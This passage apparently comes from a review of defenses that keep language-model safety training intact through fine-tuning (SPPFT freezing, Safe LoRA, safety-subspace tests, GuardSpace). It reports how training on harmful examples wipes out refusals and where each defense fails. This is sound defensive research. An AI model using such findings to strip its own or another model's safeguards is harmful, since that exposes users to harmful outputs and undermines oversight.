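Lee and colleagues also tested SPPFT's frozen layers on the four models for which *Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models* reports them. They used full fine-tuning, as SPPFT does, and 100 harmful examples. Refusal rates fell from at least 93% before training to between 0% and 19%. Freezing the published layers did not clearly work better than freezing an equal number of layers elsewhere in any of the four models. These findings are consistent with the original results on ordinary data, but limit them to data with little openly harmful content.

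All of these tests concern unintended contamination. Lee and colleagues also show that a deliberate attacker can defeat these defenses.

### Projecting an update onto alignment directions

Safe LoRA lets an adapter train freely and corrects it afterward. Hsu, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Safe LoRA*, start from the difference between a chat model's weights and those of the base model it came from:

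V = W_chat − W_base.

They assume that this difference captures what safety training added. An exact projection onto its directions multiplies the LoRA update ΔW by V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ. If V is a square matrix of full rank, however, that product is the identity and leaves every update unchanged. By default, Safe LoRA uses a faster alternative,

C = VVᵀ/‖V‖,

where ‖V‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Suppose V is diagonal with entries 0.3 and 0.1. C is then diagonal with entries of about 0.28 and 0.03. An update of size 1 in both directions shrinks to 0.28 in the direction that chat training changed most and to 0.03 in the other. The method therefore makes the update smaller as well as turning it.

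Safe LoRA applies this only to matrices where the direction of CΔW differs enough from that of ΔW. In the main test on mixed data, it changed about 11% of the adapted matrices. The table shows results for Llama-2-7B-Chat. GPT-4 rated harmfulness from 1 to 5, and the last two columns give the share of harmful requests that the model answered without any refusal phrase. Before fine-tuning, the model had a harmfulness score of 1.06 and answered 3.0% of harmful requests this way.

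| Training data | Harmfulness, LoRA | Harmfulness, Safe LoRA | No refusal, LoRA | No refusal, Safe LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful examples | 4.66 | 1.06 | 95.8% | 3.0% |
| 1,000 dialogue summaries and 100 harmful examples | 2.63 | 1.30 | 45.5% | 8.8% |
| Dialogue summaries only | 1.27 | 1.06 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Alpaca instructions | 2.25 | 1.09 | 86.7% | 6.7% |

The first row is the weakest evidence because Hsu and colleagues changed every adapted matrix in that test, and deleting the adapter would also have restored the original scores. The second row is much better evidence because the model had something useful to learn. Its score for summaries rose from 34% to 50.7% with ordinary LoRA and to 49.8% with Safe LoRA, so Safe LoRA kept about 95% of the gain. Llama-3-8B needed changes to about 35% of its adapted matrices, and its safety improved less, with the share of harmful requests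 it didn't refuse falling from 20.6% to 10.3%.

Lee and colleagues tested how much of the benefit comes from making the update smaller. They applied a similar projection to Llama-3.1-8B after two ordinary training runs on harmful data, then compared the results with those from shrinking each matrix's update by the same amount without changing its direction.

| Correction | Refusals, first run | Refusals, second run |
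|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% |
| Shrinking only | 48–78% | 28–70% |
| Projection | 88–96% | 80–94% |

Projection worked better than shrinking, so the directions carry some useful information. But shrinking alone restored many refusals, and both corrections left only 8% to 17% of the update's original size. The correction also had to cover every adapted matrix. When a moderate threshold left some matrices uncorrected, refusals stayed between 0% and 4%. The test included no useful task, so it can't show how much learning would survive such a large reduction.

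### Whether safety has its own directions

If chat training stores safety in particular directions, restricting an update to those directions should preserve useful learning and remove harm. Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, tested this on five Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. They tried the strongest directions of the difference between chat and base weights, and also the directions a base model learns when trained only on safe responses.

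First, they fine-tuned models on either mathematics problems or harmful answers. The share of each update that lay within the chat directions was about the same for both kinds of data, and no larger than the share within random directions. But the chat directions had more effect on behavior. Keeping only the part of an update that lay within them preserved more of the new mathematics skill, or more of the harm, than keeping an equally large random part.

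They then trained on a mixture of 80% mathematics and 20% harmful examples. The table shows the results of keeping half of the possible directions in each matrix. The mathematics score is the share of GSM8K problems solved, and the harmfulness score again runs from 1 to 5.

| Model and measure | Before training | Half kept, random | Half kept, chat directions | Whole update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
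| Qwen 1.5B, mathematics | 47% | 52% | 55% | 60% |
| Qwen 1.5B, harmfulness | 1.55 | 1.68 | 1.80 | 2.16 |
| Qwen 3B, mathematics | 61% | 64% | 65% | 73% |
| Qwen 3B, harmfulness | 1.47 | 1.57 | 1.69 | 1.99 |
| Qwen 7B, mathematics | 74% | 75% | 75% | 81% |
| Qwen 7B, harmfulness | 1.30 | 1.48 | 1.60 | 1.96 |

In all three models, keeping only the chat directions preserved more harm than keeping random directions did. In the 3-billion-parameter model, it preserved about a third of the gain in mathematics and about 40% of the added harm. Removing the chat directions instead also failed to separate the mathematics gain from the harm. It reduced mathematics performance faster than removing random directions did, but reduced harmfulness at a similar rate.

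Ponkshe and colleagues also measured how much the strongest directions of different updates overlap, on a scale from 0 for perpendicular sets to 1 for identical ones. The harmful update overlapped most with the mathematics update. If safety had its own directions, the harmful update should have overlapped most with the safety update, since one undoes the other. In models trained only on safe responses, the largest overlap was between the safety and mathematics updates. They found no layer that separated safety from other learning, and safety training with DPO gave the same results.

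These findings count against Hsu and colleagues' explanation for Safe LoRA but don't refute its results. Safe LoRA chooses which matrices to correct, and its default formula also shrinks the update, whereas Ponkshe and colleagues used exact projections at a fixed share of directions. Their mixture also raised harmfulness by only about half to two-thirds of a point in these models, so there was little harm to remove. The study covers only linear directions, mostly derived from weights. A method could still find useful directions by examining how the model processes harmful prompts.

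### Adapters that cannot respond to harmful prompts

GuardSpace, a method from Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *A Guardrail for Safety Preservation*, takes this approach. It runs several hundred harmful prompts through the original model and records the inputs that each layer receives. It then finds the null space of those inputs, which is the set of directions that they don't use. A matrix P removes everything outside the null space before the input reaches the adapter, so the layer computes

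(W + BAP)x.

Suppose a layer has three input dimensions and the inputs recorded from harmful prompts are nonzero only in the first two. P then keeps only the third. For any recorded input x, Px is zero, so the adapter adds nothing, however large A and B become. If every adapter is restricted this way, each layer produces the same outputs for those prompts as before, and the model begins its reply exactly as the original would. Ordinary freezing doesn't guarantee this, because a frozen layer's output can change when an earlier layer changes.

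The guarantee weakens for new prompts. An input of (0.9, 0, 0.44) lies mostly in the blocked dimensions, but P passes the 0.44 to the adapter, which can act on it. In a real model, 520 prompts of 20 tokens each would supply 10,400 input vectors, easily enough to use all 4,096 dimensions of a typical layer at least slightly. That would leave no exact null space, so a practical version presumably has to ignore very weak directions, which makes the protection approximate.

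Zhang and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on GSM8K with different shares of harmful data. The table gives the percentage of responses to unseen malicious prompts that a classifier flagged as unsafe. The original model's figure was 2.4%.

| Harmful share of the data | LoRA | Safe LoRA | GuardSpace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8.8% | 8.8% | 2.8% |
| 5% | 40.8% | 22.8% | 1.2% |
| 10% | 56.0% | 36.0% | 3.6% |
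| 15% | 34.0% | 33.2% | 2.8% |
| 20% | 60.0% | 40.8% | 2.4% |

GuardSpace kept harmfulness near its original level throughout, and its average accuracy on the mathematics problems was slightly higher than LoRA's. With 10% harmful data, it reduced unsafe responses from 30.0% to 3.2% in a Qwen model and from 50.0% to 2.8% in Gemma-2-9B. The drop in LoRA's figure at 15% suggests individual results are noisy, but GuardSpace's advantage is much larger than that noise.

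Safe LoRA performed worse here than in Hsu and colleagues' experiments. On clean data, its harmfulness and accuracy were identical to LoRA's, so its threshold probably selected no matrices to correct. A different threshold might have helped Safe LoRA, and Zhang and colleagues had some incentive to make their own method look good.

These results may seem to conflict with another finding by Ponkshe and colleagues, who compared a model's internal signals on harmful prompts and mathematics problems. The strongest directions for the two overlapped more than chance would predict, and two sets of harmful prompts were not consistently more similar to each other than to the mathematics. Blocking all the directions that harmful prompts use should therefore also block many that mathematics uses. The adapter may still be able to learn from the many weaker directions that remain, which may be enough for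 grade-school mathematics but not for a task that requires more new knowledge.

The protection also depends on the number of prompts used. With 120 prompts, 24.8% of responses were unsafe, while with more than about 220 the figure settled at 4% to 6%. Prompts from different collections gave similar results. GuardSpace is designed to allow changes in the model's answers to harmless prompts, so it offers no clear protection against emergent misalignment.

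### Locating a behavior and protecting it

In the side-by-side experiments of Lee and colleagues, Llama models were trained on 100 harmful examples. Without a freeze, restoring the original signals at layer 15 brought refusals back to between 77% and 91%, although training had also changed the layers above. This shows where one kind of training run did its damage, but a freeze has to rule out every other change that would have the same effect. With layers 0 to 17 frozen, refusals disappeared just as completely, and restoring the original signals worked only from about layer 27, because the damage had moved to layers that could still change. Lee and colleagues point to a similar result from research on editing facts in language models, where the layer that seems to hold a fact is not the best one to edit.

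Recognizing a harmful request is also different from refusing it. Lee and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the original Llama model's internal signals to separate harmful prompts from harmless ones, then applied it unchanged to the damaged models. It still scored a randomly chosen harmful prompt above a harmless one at least 89% of the time, even when the models had almost stopped refusing. New classifiers did nearly as well on base models without safety training. *Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models* identifies its safety layers by whether they distinguish malicious questions from normal ones. Such layers could therefore keep making that distinction in a model that no longer refuses.

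GuardSpace allows a direct comparison because it both freezes weights and uses the projection P to restrict the effect of the update. It splits each weight matrix into components by their relevance to harmful prompts, trains only the least relevant ones, and freezes the rest. Zhang and colleagues tested the freezing and the projection separately, with 10% harmful data.

| Method | Unsafe responses | Mathematics |
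|---|---|---|
| Ordinary LoRA | 56.0% | 23.8% |
| Safety-relevant components frozen, no projection | 52.0% | 28.6% |
| Projection only | 5.2% | 26.2% |
| Both | 3.6% | 28.0% |

Freezing the components identified as relevant to safety barely reduced unsafe responses, while the projection removed most of them. The projection doesn't require knowing which weights produce a refusal. It limits how any adapter update can change the model's handling of harmful prompts. This protects the model only to the extent that the chosen prompts resemble the requests users will send.
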